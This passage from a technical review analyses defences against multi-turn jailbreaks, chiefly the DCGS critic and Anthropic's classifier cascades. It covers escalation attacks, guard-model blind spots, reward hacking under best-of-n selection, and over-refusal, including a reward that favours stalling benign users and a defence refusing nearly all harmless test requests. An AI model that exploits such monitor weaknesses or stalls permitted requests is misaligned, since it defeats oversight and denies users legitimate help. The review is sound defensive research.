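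The rule also ignores how good the candidates are overall. Scores of −5.0, −5.8 and −6.5 give the same probabilities as 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, because only the differences matter. DCGS has no decision threshold, so if all five replies are harmful, it sends a harmful one. If each reply independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, all five are harmful 3% of the time. If an attacker raises that chance to 90%, all five are harmful 59% of the time. A developer could cover the case where all five are harmful by adding a critic that can block replies.

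### What the reward encourages

The reward is the sum of two scores, each 0 or 1. A guard model such as Llama Guard classifies whether the reply is harmless. A language model judges whether the reply is helpful, but this score counts only in benign conversations. The simulator assigns each simulated user a goal and a label that marks the conversation as benign or not. The critic does not have this label when it is deployed.

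| Conversation | Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Correct, safe answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within one turn, this works as intended. Refusing a benign user costs a point, and so does helping an attacker.

Over several turns, the published definitions reward the target model for stalling a benign user, unless the team's code treats the end of a conversation differently. A simulated conversation ends when the benign user gets the answer. If the model answers at once, the return is 2. If it refuses first and answers in the next turn, the return is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, and ten refusals in a row would earn about 9.6. The goal completion rate (GCR) might not reveal such stalling, because it ignores how soon the answer comes.

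The critic also depends on the guard model, which supplies the harmlessness part of the reward. If the guard model regularly passes a certain kind of harmful reply, the critic learns that such replies earn a point. Including later rewards does not correct this error, because they come from the same guard model.

### How the first critic learns

It would be possible to train the critic by waiting for each conversation to end and adding up the rewards. Belaire and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate with the help of the next estimate. After each turn, the target for the critic's score is

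target = *r* + γ × (average *Q* of the guesses in the next turn)

and training reduces the squared difference between the score and this target. Suppose the critic scored a guess at 1.5, the reply earned a reward of 1, and the next turn's five guesses have an average score of 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1.89, so training moves the score up a little. If the next turn had gone badly, with an average score of 0.1, the target would have been 1.10 and the score would have moved down. Over many conversations, the effect of a harmful reply travels backwards in this way, one turn at a time, to the guesses that led to it.

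The target model generates the next turn's candidate replies without help from the critic. A candidate's score therefore estimates what would happen if the system sent that reply now and the target model handled the rest of the conversation unguided.

Training adds two fixed guesses to the *K* from the model, one that the user is benign and one that the user is malicious. Without them, all five of the model's guesses might treat an attacker as benign, and the critic would have no data on the reward for guessing that the user is malicious.

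The critic is a small network, called a "head", attached to the last layer of a frozen language model that reads the conversation and the guess. The main text calls the head linear, like a linear probe, but the appendix describes two layers. The first turns 4,096 activations into 2,048 numbers and sets the negative ones to 0, and the second combines these into one score. A linear head would have about 4,000 weights, whereas the two-layer version has about 8.4 million, though both are tiny next to the billions in the frozen model. The difference matters to anyone rebuilding the critic, because two layers can respond to combinations of activations that a weighted sum can't capture.

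Training used about 50,000 conversation-action pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about six hours on two H100 data-centre graphics processors, and most of that time was spent generating the conversations. The team compared *K* = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and chose 5 to balance performance and computation.

### Scoring the words of a reply

The second critic rates replies that can be hundreds of tokens long, so the credit assignment problem recurs, this time among the tokens of a reply. Belaire and colleagues estimate each token's contribution by masking it, or removing it from the finished reply, and measuring how much the reward drops.

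Some words matter only in combination. Suppose the tutoring assistant answers a question about the rules with "Never hand in work that is not yours." Removing "never" makes the sentence recommend cheating, but removing "not" as well makes it acceptable again. The method therefore masks tokens one at a time and in pairs.

Suppose the full sentence scores 2, the version without "never" scores 0, the version without "not" scores 1 because it is harmless but useless, and the version without either word scores 2. A token's contribution is the average drop in score over the masked versions that lack it. For "never" this is ((2 − 0) + (2 − 2))/2 = 1, and for "not" it is ((2 − 1) + (2 − 2))/2 = 0.5.

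Even with pairs only, the number of versions grows quickly, so the system masks only the *k* tokens that get the most attention in the language model's last layer. This gives *k*(*k* + 1)/2 versions, or 55 for ten tokens, compared with 1,023 for every possible combination. The system needs the masked versions only in training, because the critic learns to predict the result.

The reward at this stage has an extra term, the cosine similarity between the reply and the chosen guess. It compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent their meanings, and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The term is meant to keep replies concise and in line with the guess. However, a guess that names a harmful aim may resemble a reply that fulfils it, because both are about the same subject. The harmlessness reward then has to outweigh the similarity term.

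A temporal-difference rule then gives each token a value, which is its own contribution plus the discounted value expected from the tokens after it:

*Q*<sub>i</sub> = ρ<sub>i</sub> + γ × (expected *Q*<sub>i+1</sub>)

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of token *i*. A reply's score is the average value of its tokens, and the softmax uses these averages.

Averaging can give a reply a higher score when its important token comes later. Suppose only one token in a ten-token reply contributes anything, with ρ = 1, and the model would always continue in the same way. If that token comes first, the other nine have a value of 0 and the average is 0.1. If it comes last, its contribution also counts towards the value of every earlier token, and the average is about 0.96. Belaire and colleagues object to a simpler scheme because it assumes that later tokens are worth more, but their own average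 brings back much of this assumption. The masking method still did better than the simpler schemes in a comparison on medical conversations.

### Why sampling raises the expected score

Belaire and colleagues prove with a little calculus that sampling with the critic never lowers the expected score, however small *K* is.

The *K* candidates have scores *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>K</sub>. Each candidate has a weight proportional to exp(λ*X*<sub>i</sub>), where λ ranges from 0 to 1, and *A*(λ) is the weighted average of the scores.

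1. At λ = 0, every weight is 1/*K*, so *A*(0) is the plain average.
2. At λ = 1, the weights are those of the softmax, so *A*(1) is the expected score after sampling.
3. As λ increases, each weight *w*<sub>i</sub> changes at the rate *w*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>i</sub> − *A*). Candidates above the average gain weight and those below it lose weight.
4. The average therefore changes at the rate Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>i</sub> − *A*)². This is the weighted variance of the scores, which can't be negative.
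5. So *A* never falls between λ = 0 and λ = 1, and it rises unless all the scores are equal.

For the three scores in the example, *A* rises from 0.23 at λ = 0 to 0.42 at λ = 0.5 and 0.58 at λ = 1.

This result applies to a single set of candidates. To compare the system with the unguided target model, the proof assumes that the model draws the candidates independently from its usual distribution. The plain average of their scores then has the same expected value as the score of a single unguided reply.

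The prompts in the appendix don't meet this assumption. The model writes its guesses one after another, with the earlier ones in view and instructions to make each one different. Steps 1 to 5 still hold, but they show only that the critic does better than a random pick from the list. If the instruction to vary the guesses makes many of them far-fetched, a random pick may be worse than the model's natural first guess, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the critic's choice is worse too.

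A second result describes what happens when *K* is very large. The sampling probabilities then approach an "exponentially tilted" version of the target model's own distribution π:

π⁺(*g* | *s*) = π(*g* | *s*) × exp(*Q*(*s*, *g*)) / *Z*(*s*)

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model produces the right guess only 10% of the time, and the critic scores it 2 points above all others. Tilting multiplies its weight by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the rest, which raises its probability to 45%. With five independent guesses, the right one is missing from the list 59% of the time, and its overall probability is only 28%. The critic can't choose a guess that the model never made.

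The probabilities approach this limit at a rate that depends on the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. For *n* candidates with scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/*n*. At τ = 1 and *n* = 5, this is 0.05, so five candidates come close to the limit. DCGS scores can spread more widely because they add up rewards over several turns. If they cover a range of 5 points, the bound for the same τ and *n* is 7.3, which is too large to be useful.

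### When a higher score means a safer reply

The proof does not depend on how the critic scores replies, so it would hold even if the scores had nothing to do with safety. It guarantees a higher score by the critic's own estimate, which makes replies safer only if that estimate is accurate.

Suppose the critic in the example is wrong, and the guess with a score of 1.0 leads to a harmful reply while the other two lead to safe ones. A random choice would be safe 67% of the time, but the critic's choice would be safe only 40% of the time, even though it raises the expected score from 0.23 to 0.58.

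If *Q* were exactly the unguided model's expected return, a standard theorem in reinforcement learning would show that choosing a guess with an above-average *Q* in every turn raises the return of the whole conversation. That would fill the gap in the proof. But *Q* is an estimate learned from simulated users, and the return depends on the guard model and the judge.

Choosing among candidates also makes a critic's errors matter more, because a reply can get a high score either by being good or by being overrated. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. If all candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score overstates the reply's quality by an average of 1.16 points among five candidates, 1.54 among ten, and 2.51 among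 a hundred. The randomness of softmax sampling sometimes lets a poor reply through, but it also limits this overstatement. At τ = 1, the average overstatement levels off at 1 point as the number of candidates grows.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, expected true quality changes direction at most once as selection on the score becomes stronger. In the typical bad case, quality improves at first and then declines while the score keeps rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy under best-of-n rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

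These results don't come from multi-turn jailbreaks, and five candidates are few enough that DCGS may well stay below the peak. But the results mean a developer can't assume that more candidates will make the system safer. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak requires examples whose true quality is known. For a defence against jailbreaks, this would mean checking a sample of replies with something more reliable than the guard model that trained the critic.

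### The regret term

A guess that works well with honest users may be disastrous with an attacker, so Belaire and colleagues built a second version of their system, Robust DCGS, which adds a regret term to the first critic. It resisted more attacks than the plain version in their main tests, but its published formula seems to favour the wrong guesses.

The idea comes from earlier work on robots and games. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, considered an adversary who tampers with what a system observes, for example by altering a speed limit sign. For each action, they measured how much reward the system could lose if the true situation differed from the observed one:

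regret = (reward if the observation is true) − (lowest reward in any situation that could look the same)

Suppose keeping up speed scores 10 if the sign is genuine and −20 if someone has altered it, while slowing down scores 6 and 2 in the same two cases. The regrets are 30 and 4, so a system that minimises regret slows down. Regret should be subtracted in this calculation, because a large value marks a fragile action.

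In Robust DCGS, the minimum has a different meaning. For each guess, the regret δ is

δ(*s*, *g*) = *r*(*s*, *g*) − *r*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) + γ × (expected δ in the next turn)

where *r*<sub>min</sub>(*s*) is the lowest reward among the *K* guesses in the current turn. The formula no longer compares one action across several possible situations. It compares one guess with its rivals, so a large δ marks a guess that is much better than the worst one. The paper describes the quantity in both ways, first as how far a guess's value degrades and then as how far it improves on the worst plausible guess. The sampling formula still subtracts it:

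P(*g*<sub>i</sub>) ∝ exp(β*Q*<sub>i</sub> − (1 − β)δ<sub>i</sub>)

The team tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.2 worked best. A simple test is a final turn with two guesses, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0.

| | Better guess | Worse guess |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 1 | 0 |
| δ | 1 | 0 |
| Score as printed, 0.2*Q* − 0.8δ | −0.6 | 0 |
| Probability as printed | 35% | 65% |
| Score with a plus sign, 0.2*Q* + 0.8δ | 1.0 | 0 |
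| Probability with a plus sign | 73% | 27% |

As printed, the formula chooses the worse guess about 65% of the time, which is less safe than tossing a coin. The improvement theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to whatever score goes into the softmax. In this example, the expected combined score rises from −0.30 to −0.21, while the expected reward falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

The result doesn't depend on the particular rewards. In a final turn, *r*<sub>min</sub> is the same for every guess, and the printed score equals (2β − 1)*r* plus a constant. Better guesses score higher only when β is above 0.5. At 0.5 every guess scores the same, so the choice is random, and at 0.2 worse guesses score higher.

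For earlier turns, let *M* be the return the system would get if each turn earned only the lowest reward among its guesses. If both critics are accurate, the two recursions give δ = *Q* − *M*. With β = 0.2, the printed score is then −0.6*Q* + 0.8*M*. The *M* term is sensible because it favours guesses that lead to situations where even a bad guess does little harm, but the *Q* term counts against guesses with a high expected return. The formula therefore ranks the better of two guesses first only if its lead in *M* is more than three quarters of its lead in *Q*.

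Changing the minus to a plus fixes the final turn but not the earlier ones. The score becomes *Q* − 0.8*M*, which favours guesses that lead to situations where a bad guess does great harm. A more promising correction follows the 2023 study, which subtracted weighted regret from the full value. For DCGS, the score would be *Q* − 0.8δ, which equals 0.2*Q* + 0.8*M*. Both parts then have the right sign, and the better guess in the example above gets a probability of 55%. This score would also match the stated aim of balancing expected performance against the worst case.

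The discrepancy remains unresolved. The formula may contain a printing error, or the code may define the minimum differently. The team may also have used the formula as printed, with the useful part, *M*, outweighing the harmful part over long conversations. Robust DCGS's better test results don't show which explanation is right, so anyone rebuilding the system should check the team's code before copying the formula.

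## How well did the reply-choosing critic do in simulated attacks?

Belaire and colleagues tested Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS) in conversations between a target model and a second language model that played the user. Their source datasets contain single requests, so they gave each request to the simulated user as a hidden goal. The request's label in the dataset determined whether the conversation counted as adversarial or benign.

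A simulated attacker opens with vague questions and escalates towards the goal over several turns, as in Crescendo attacks. In the medical conversations, benign users also lead up to their question slowly, so a critic can't do well just by treating a slow approach as a sign of attack. A conversation ends when a benign user gets an answer or the target model writes something harmful.

The goals came from four datasets:

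- CARES-18k contains patients' questions to a clinical assistant. Some are harmless, some only look harmful, and some are attacks.
- WildJailbreak contains ordinary requests as well as open and disguised attacks.
- RedBench is a large collection from which the team took known jailbreak texts and harmless requests that look harmful.
- HarmBench contains only openly harmful requests, so it gives a defence success rate (DSR) but no goal completion rate (GCR).

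The team trained five critics from different random starting points and tested them on five sets of 100 entries kept out of training. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, served as both the target model and the frozen model under the critic.

### Results against other defences

In the table, each pair of figures gives DSR and then GCR, in percent. Robust DCGS is the version with the regret term.

| Defence | HarmBench (DSR only) | RedBench | WildJailbreak | CARES-18k |
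|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DCGS | 68.1 | 64.6 / 95.0 | 69.0 / 90.0 | 62.5 / 95.0 |
| Plain DCGS | 44.5 | 56.6 / 97.5 | 60.5 / 99.0 | 56.1 / 97.5 |
| CAT | 26.2 | 34.4 / 75.8 | 30.0 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 80.0 |
| DCR | 49.0 | 56.7 / 99.0 | 23.2 / 93.1 | 17.3 / 82.8 |
| TPO | 38.9 | 52.1 / 99.2 | 60.0 / 90.0 | 14.0 / 95.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 13.7 | 15.0 / 63.0 | 56.0 / 20.0 | 2.0 / 45.0 |
| GPT-4o, no added defence | 5.0 | 8.8 / 100.0 | 45.0 / 99.0 | 5.0 / 90.0 |

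CAT is a version of Zephyr-7B trained on attacks, which makes it the closest comparison. DCR is a model fine-tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests, TPO revises each reply using written feedback, and SmoothLLM randomly alters the prompt to break up strings of characters that trigger a jailbreak.

Robust DCGS had the highest DSR on three datasets, and its results varied much less than those of the other defences. On CARES-18k, CAT stopped slightly more attacks but left four times as many benign users without a correct answer. In 1,000 conversations that included ten attacks, CAT would stop six or seven attacks and fail 198 benign users in this way. Robust DCGS would stop about six attacks and fail about 50 benign users.

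CAT's lead of 2.5 points may also be noise, and the team gives no error margins for these results. If a DSR near 60% came from 500 attacks, chance could move it by about 4 points in either direction. With 250 attacks, the margin would be about 6 points. The other defences may have been tested on fewer attacks. All 16 figures for CAT, TPO, SmoothLLM and GPT-4o on CARES-18k and WildJailbreak are whole numbers, which would be unlikely with 500 conversations unless the team rounded them.

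Plain DCGS did not clearly stop more attacks than the best competitor on any of the four datasets. CAT beat it by 8.9 points on CARES-18k, and DCR beat it by 4.5 points on HarmBench. TPO came within half a point of it on WildJailbreak, and DCR matched it on RedBench. The claim to the best DSR therefore depends on the regret term, whose published formula seems to favour the wrong guesses. On WildJailbreak, the regret term raised DSR by 8.5 points but lowered GCR by 9. Its largest DSR gain, 23.6 points, was on HarmBench, which has no benign requests, so its effect on them could not be measured there.

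### Guiding a stronger model

In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the guesses and replies, and a critic built on Zephyr-7B chose among them. The ± figures show the spread across the trained critics or repeated runs.

| Target model | CARES-18k, DSR | CARES-18k, GCR | WildJailbreak, DSR | WildJailbreak, GCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.9 ± 4.2 | 99.0 ± 3.1 | 48.3 ± 3.1 | 98.0 ± 2.2 |
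| With medium reasoning | 50.0 ± 5.6 | 99.4 ± 3.5 | 50.8 ± 2.6 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |
| With plain DCGS | 58.1 ± 5.5 | 96.0 ± 2.5 | 61.3 ± 5.9 | 98.5 ± 2.5 |
| With Robust DCGS | 75.5 ± 1.8 | 96.2 ± 1.8 | 71.3 ± 3.8 | 98.5 ± 2.1 |

This comparison is the best evidence for DCGS because it tests the same target model with and without the defence. On CARES-18k, Robust DCGS reduced the share of successful attacks from 54.1% to 24.5%, while GCR fell by less than 3 points. On WildJailbreak, DSR rose by 23 points and GCR did not fall. A developer who can only rent a large model could therefore defend it better by adding a small critic, at least against this attacker.

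It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the critic. DCGS also makes the target model write down what the user may want before it replies, which could help by itself. In *TRACE*'s tests on a Llama model, just adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 44.0%, although full compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%. Belaire and colleagues included medium reasoning as a stand-in for two-stage thinking, but general reasoning differs from being told to consider the user's intent.

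A better control would keep every step of DCGS but choose among the candidate replies at random. Any gain over that control would come from the critic. The scoring evidently matters, because the two versions of DCGS differ only in how they score the guesses, and Robust DCGS had a DSR 17.4 points higher than plain DCGS on CARES-18k. Without the control, though, plain DCGS could be better or worse than a random choice.

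The published results also don't include a critic trained only on the current turn's reward. Belaire and colleagues state that predicting later rewards works better than using single-turn rewards, which is the central idea of DCGS. They could test this directly by setting the discount γ to 0 and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

### Other base models and guard models

The team also trained critics on two other models, each of which then chose among its own replies.

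| Base model and version | HarmBench (DSR only) | RedBench | WildJailbreak | CARES-18k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 73.4 | 81.7 / 96.9 | 76.8 / 89.8 | 67.9 / 96.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, robust | 78.3 | 89.8 / 95.6 | 81.9 / 85.4 | 72.1 / 96.8 |
| Llama 8B, plain | 66.0 | 72.3 / 82.5 | 72.4 / 73.9 | 43.6 / 86.5 |
| Llama 8B, robust | 70.2 | 89.1 / 89.5 | 71.4 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 86.7 |

With Zephyr-7B included, the robust version had a higher DSR in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the advantage of the regret term probably does not come from just one model or dataset. This makes it somewhat more likely that the formula contains a printing error.

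Belaire and colleagues conclude that DCGS remains effective across model families, but they don't report how the three models perform without it. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether DCGS helps each model, or by how much. Qwen's high DSR may come largely from its own safety training. Llama's GCR of about 74% on WildJailbreak may likewise reflect Llama's own tendency to refuse, since a critic can't choose a helpful reply that the model never wrote.

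The choice of guard model for the training reward mattered less. With Zephyr-7B and Robust DCGS, the small ShieldGemma-2B gave a DSR of 65.3% on CARES-18k and 68.1% on WildJailbreak, about as good as the 62.5% and 69.0% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2 gave 58.4% and 63.9%. GCR was at least 90% with all three. Belaire and colleagues don't state whether one fixed guard model judged all the test replies, which makes these differences less informative. If each critic's own guard model also judged its test, a lenient guard would produce a high DSR without making the replies safer.

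### Survival over many turns

The team also plotted survival curves, which show the share of adversarial conversations still free of harmful output after each turn. They report that the curves for both versions of DCGS stayed above those for the other defences at every turn and declined more slowly. They conclude that DCGS is better suited to long conversations.

Survival curves are useful here because DSR depends on how many turns the attacker gets. If a defence failed in 4.6% of the remaining conversations at each turn, its DSR would be about 62% with a ten-turn limit and 39% with a twenty-turn limit. Belaire and colleagues do not state their turn limit or name the model that played the user or the one that judged helpfulness, so their DSR figures are hard to compare with those of any other study.

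*TRACE* uses a single number to measure how much a defence increases the effort attackers need per success. It divides the average effort per goal by the ASR, then divides the result by the same figure for the undefended model. For example, if an attacker uses 10 turns per goal and succeeds half the time, each success takes an average of 20 turns. If each success against the undefended model takes 5 turns, the defence has multiplied the effort by four. For *TRACE*'s own defence, the factor ranged from 3.1 to 121.9, depending on the attack. Belaire and colleagues could calculate the same measure from the data behind their survival curves.

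Although the curves fall slowly, many attacks still succeed. Zephyr-7B with Robust DCGS gave harmful help in 31 to 38% of adversarial conversations, and the best combination, which used Qwen, did so in 10 to 28%. An attacker can also start again, and repetition helps. When *TRACE* let an automated attacker make repeated single-message attempts on its defended Llama model, the ASR rose from 11.7% after three attempts to 38.3% after ten. A similar test of DCGS would give the attacker several fresh conversations for each goal and count the goals it never achieves. Another test would add a critic that blocks the chosen reply if it is still harmful, and measure how far DSR rises and GCR falls.

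### A judge that matches the training reward

The simulator evaluates each reply by the same criteria as the training reward. A guard model, apparently Llama Guard 3 in the main tests, classifies the reply as harmless or not. The DCGS critic learned to predict these classifications, whereas other teams built the competing defences for other purposes.

A very simple defence could exploit this overlap by running Llama Guard 3 on every reply and sending a refusal instead whenever it flagged one as harmful. If Llama Guard 3 were also the judge, the system's DSR would be close to 100%, no matter how many harmful replies Llama Guard 3 missed. The gains from DCGS may be real, but the test can't distinguish safer replies from replies that Llama Guard 3 merely doesn't flag.

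Studies that compare automatic judges with people raise concerns about the judges' accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies labelled by people. A dedicated safety classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose models prompted as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

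In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models. On a balanced selection of these, four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3, were right only slightly more than half the time. Judges would do better on all replies, because another automatic judge had already flagged every reply in the set as harmful, which left out most of the clear refusals that any judge would get right. But the judges were also often wrong when they agreed, so adding a second automatic judge to the DCGS test would not be enough. People would have to label a sample of replies from every defence, without knowing which defence had produced them.

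Errors by the judge could make DCGS look worse as well as better. A conversation counts as lost at the first reply that the judge flags, so longer conversations are more likely to be lost to a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, a safe model would lose 18% of ten-turn conversations.

GPT-4o's DSR on HarmBench was only 5%, so the judge counted 95% of attacks as successful when a simulated user had a general instruction to escalate. The attack success rate may be this high because the test uses a strict definition of failure or allows long conversations. Human labels would show whether those GPT-4o replies were harmful.

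### Missing competitors and real users

None of the competing defences in the main test was a critic that follows the conversation. SmoothLLM targets strings of characters that a gradual-escalation attack doesn't need, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well DCGS works. Better competitors were available, such as the neural barrier function from *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* and TurnGate, from *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The comparison should also include ordinary guard models; Gong and colleagues included three of them alongside two conversation trackers. All of these defences should protect the same target model in the same simulator, with a judge that none of them used in training.

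No one appears to have independently replicated the DCGS results or published a reply to them. The team has released its code, so other researchers could run these comparisons.

The simulated attacker is probably also too easy to defend against. It reacts to the target model's replies, but it doesn't learn from failed attacks or search for weaknesses in the critic. Training and test conversations come from the same kind of simulator, so the critic is tested on new goals but not on new ways of pursuing them. DCGS needs at least to be tested on attack methods left out of training, as in *TRACE*, and then against an attacker that adapts to the critic.

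Simulated benign users raise a similar problem for the goal completion rate (GCR). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents completed more tasks with them than with real users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. They found that tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated users were also worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

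These studies did not involve attacks or medical questions, so they can't show how much to adjust the DCGS results. But a real patient may be frightened, leave out an important fact, or become angry after a refusal, and a critic could mistake any of these for signs of an attack. The GCR of 95% on CARES-18k is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for real patients. A test in which real patients ask honest questions and human testers try to obtain forbidden answers would measure both rates without simulated users.

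## What does a critic cost to run, and how often does it stop harmless users?

A critic screens every conversation, but very few conversations are attacks, so harmless users account for most of the computation and can account for most of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues designed the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to reduce computation without refusing more harmless requests, and evaluated it on real traffic to Claude and on test attacks.

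### One message through a cascade

Suppose a student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 how inspectors find hidden stocks of chemical weapons. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe scores the activations at every token. For about 94.5% of traffic the score stays below a first threshold and nothing else happens. For the other 5.5%, the system sends the exchange to a second critic, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

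*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55*z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45*z*<sub>classifier</sub>

Suppose the probe's score is 1.5, the classifier's score is −3, and the system refuses when the combined score is above 0. The combined score is about −0.53, so the student gets the answer. If the classifier's score were −1 instead, the combined score would be about 0.38 and the system would stop the reply.

A false alarm by the probe leads only to a second check, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reach the second critic and 50 end in a refusal. Missing an attack is more serious, because the second critic never receives the exchange. If the probe escalated 98% of attacks and the combined score stopped 97% of those, the system would stop about 95% of all attacks.

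Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The compute figures are relative to Anthropic's own version of the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

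In the first cascade, a small first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that stage's compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The second stage then reads 5.5% of traffic, which averages 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth of the first cascade's total.

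Cascades account for only part of the saving. Even without a first stage, the newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third.

The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the target model. If Anthropic's later version of that system added about as much, the cascade with a probe adds less than 1%. An increase that small is no longer a good reason for a company that runs its own model to do without a critic. A business that rents a model can't use the probe, and would have to pay for something closer to the first cascade.

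### What the refusal rates measure

All these figures come from Anthropic. The 0.050% figure is from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored live traffic without controlling what users received. The rates come from different periods and Claude models, so small differences between them may reflect what people happened to ask.

The cascade with a probe refused slightly more often than the two systems before it, so its advantage over them is a lower running cost. It refused about a third less often than the older pair of classifiers. The study also cites a much larger drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the rate published for the original system in 2025.

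A refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as false alarms, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refused users were harmless. It covers only critics that screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A critic that also screened for fraud, self-harm and hacking would probably stop more people.

### Several model calls per turn

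Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS) needs much more computation, because the target model writes *K* guesses at the user's intent and then *K* replies. Belaire and colleagues report no running times, but if *K* = 5, each guess is 40 tokens and each reply is 300 tokens, the model writes 5 × (40 + 300) = 1,700 tokens, about 5.7 times the 300 it sends. The critics also have to process all five guesses and all five replies.

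The user also waits longer. The target model writes its candidate replies one after another, and the second critic scores only complete replies, so the user sees nothing until the candidates are finished. An exchange classifier lets the user read the reply as the target model writes it.

THRD, the defence that combines three judgements about risk, writes only one reply but calls a language model up to three more times per turn. Ma and colleagues timed each call on a single consumer graphics card:

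| Call | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the latest message | 3.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Intent shown by the history | 9.6 s | 17.2 s |
| Possible harm in the previous reply | 1.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Total | 15.2 s | 22.2 s |

They suggest shortening the history or merging the first two calls. A developer may also be able to avoid part of the delay without changing the judgements. The formula uses the history and reply judgements from the previous turn, so the developer could compute both while the user is reading. The next answer would then wait only for the first call, which takes 3 to 4 seconds, although the total computation would stay the same.

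SAGE, a defence for single messages, took 5.4 and 8.3 seconds on the same two models. It was faster, but on Llama it refused 99.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, against 18.8% for THRD. Ma and colleagues traced most of THRD's false alarms to the score for the latest message, which was triggered by single words such as "kill" in a question about computer processes. On Qwen, a prompt that directed attention to the structure of the request reduced these false alarms.

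A developer could reserve these methods for turns that a low-compute critic has escalated. If DCGS ran on only 5.5% of turns, its 1,400 extra tokens would average 77 per turn across all turns. But DCGS and THRD are most useful when an attack still looks innocent, and the low-compute critic is least likely to escalate those turns. Neither team tested such a combination.

### Small error rates over many exchanges

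A false alarm rate for one exchange understates what a regular user will experience. Suppose a critic wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 exchanges is

1 − 0.999<sup>30</sup> ≈ 3%

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same subjects and phrases will trigger the critic repeatedly. In an extreme case, 1% of users are biologists whose exchanges trigger it 10% of the time, and no other users' exchanges trigger it. The average rate is still 0.1%, but a biologist has a 96% chance of being stopped at least once in 30 exchanges. A company that publishes only the average would miss this group.

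How a system responds to a false alarm matters as much as how often false alarms occur. If a critic had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless turn, independently of the others, THRD's rule of refusing every later turn after a flag would raise the average share of refused turns in a harmless 30-turn conversation from 0.1% to about 1.5%.

As with the hierarchical detector, most flags can be wrong even when the critic is very accurate. Suppose 10 million exchanges include 100 real attacks, and the critic raises 5,000 flags and catches 95 of the attacks:

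95 / 5,000 = 1.9%

About 2% of the flags are correct, although the critic catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If the critic caught 950 of 1,000 attacks with the same number of flags, 19% of the flags would be correct. The number of real attacks is the hardest of these quantities to measure, since a company knows only about the attacks it has found. A flag alone is therefore weak grounds for closing an account.

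### What can follow a flag

Refusal is the simplest response, but a harmless user loses the whole answer. The system can instead ask the target model for a more cautious reply, as THRD does at medium risk, or pass the request to another model.

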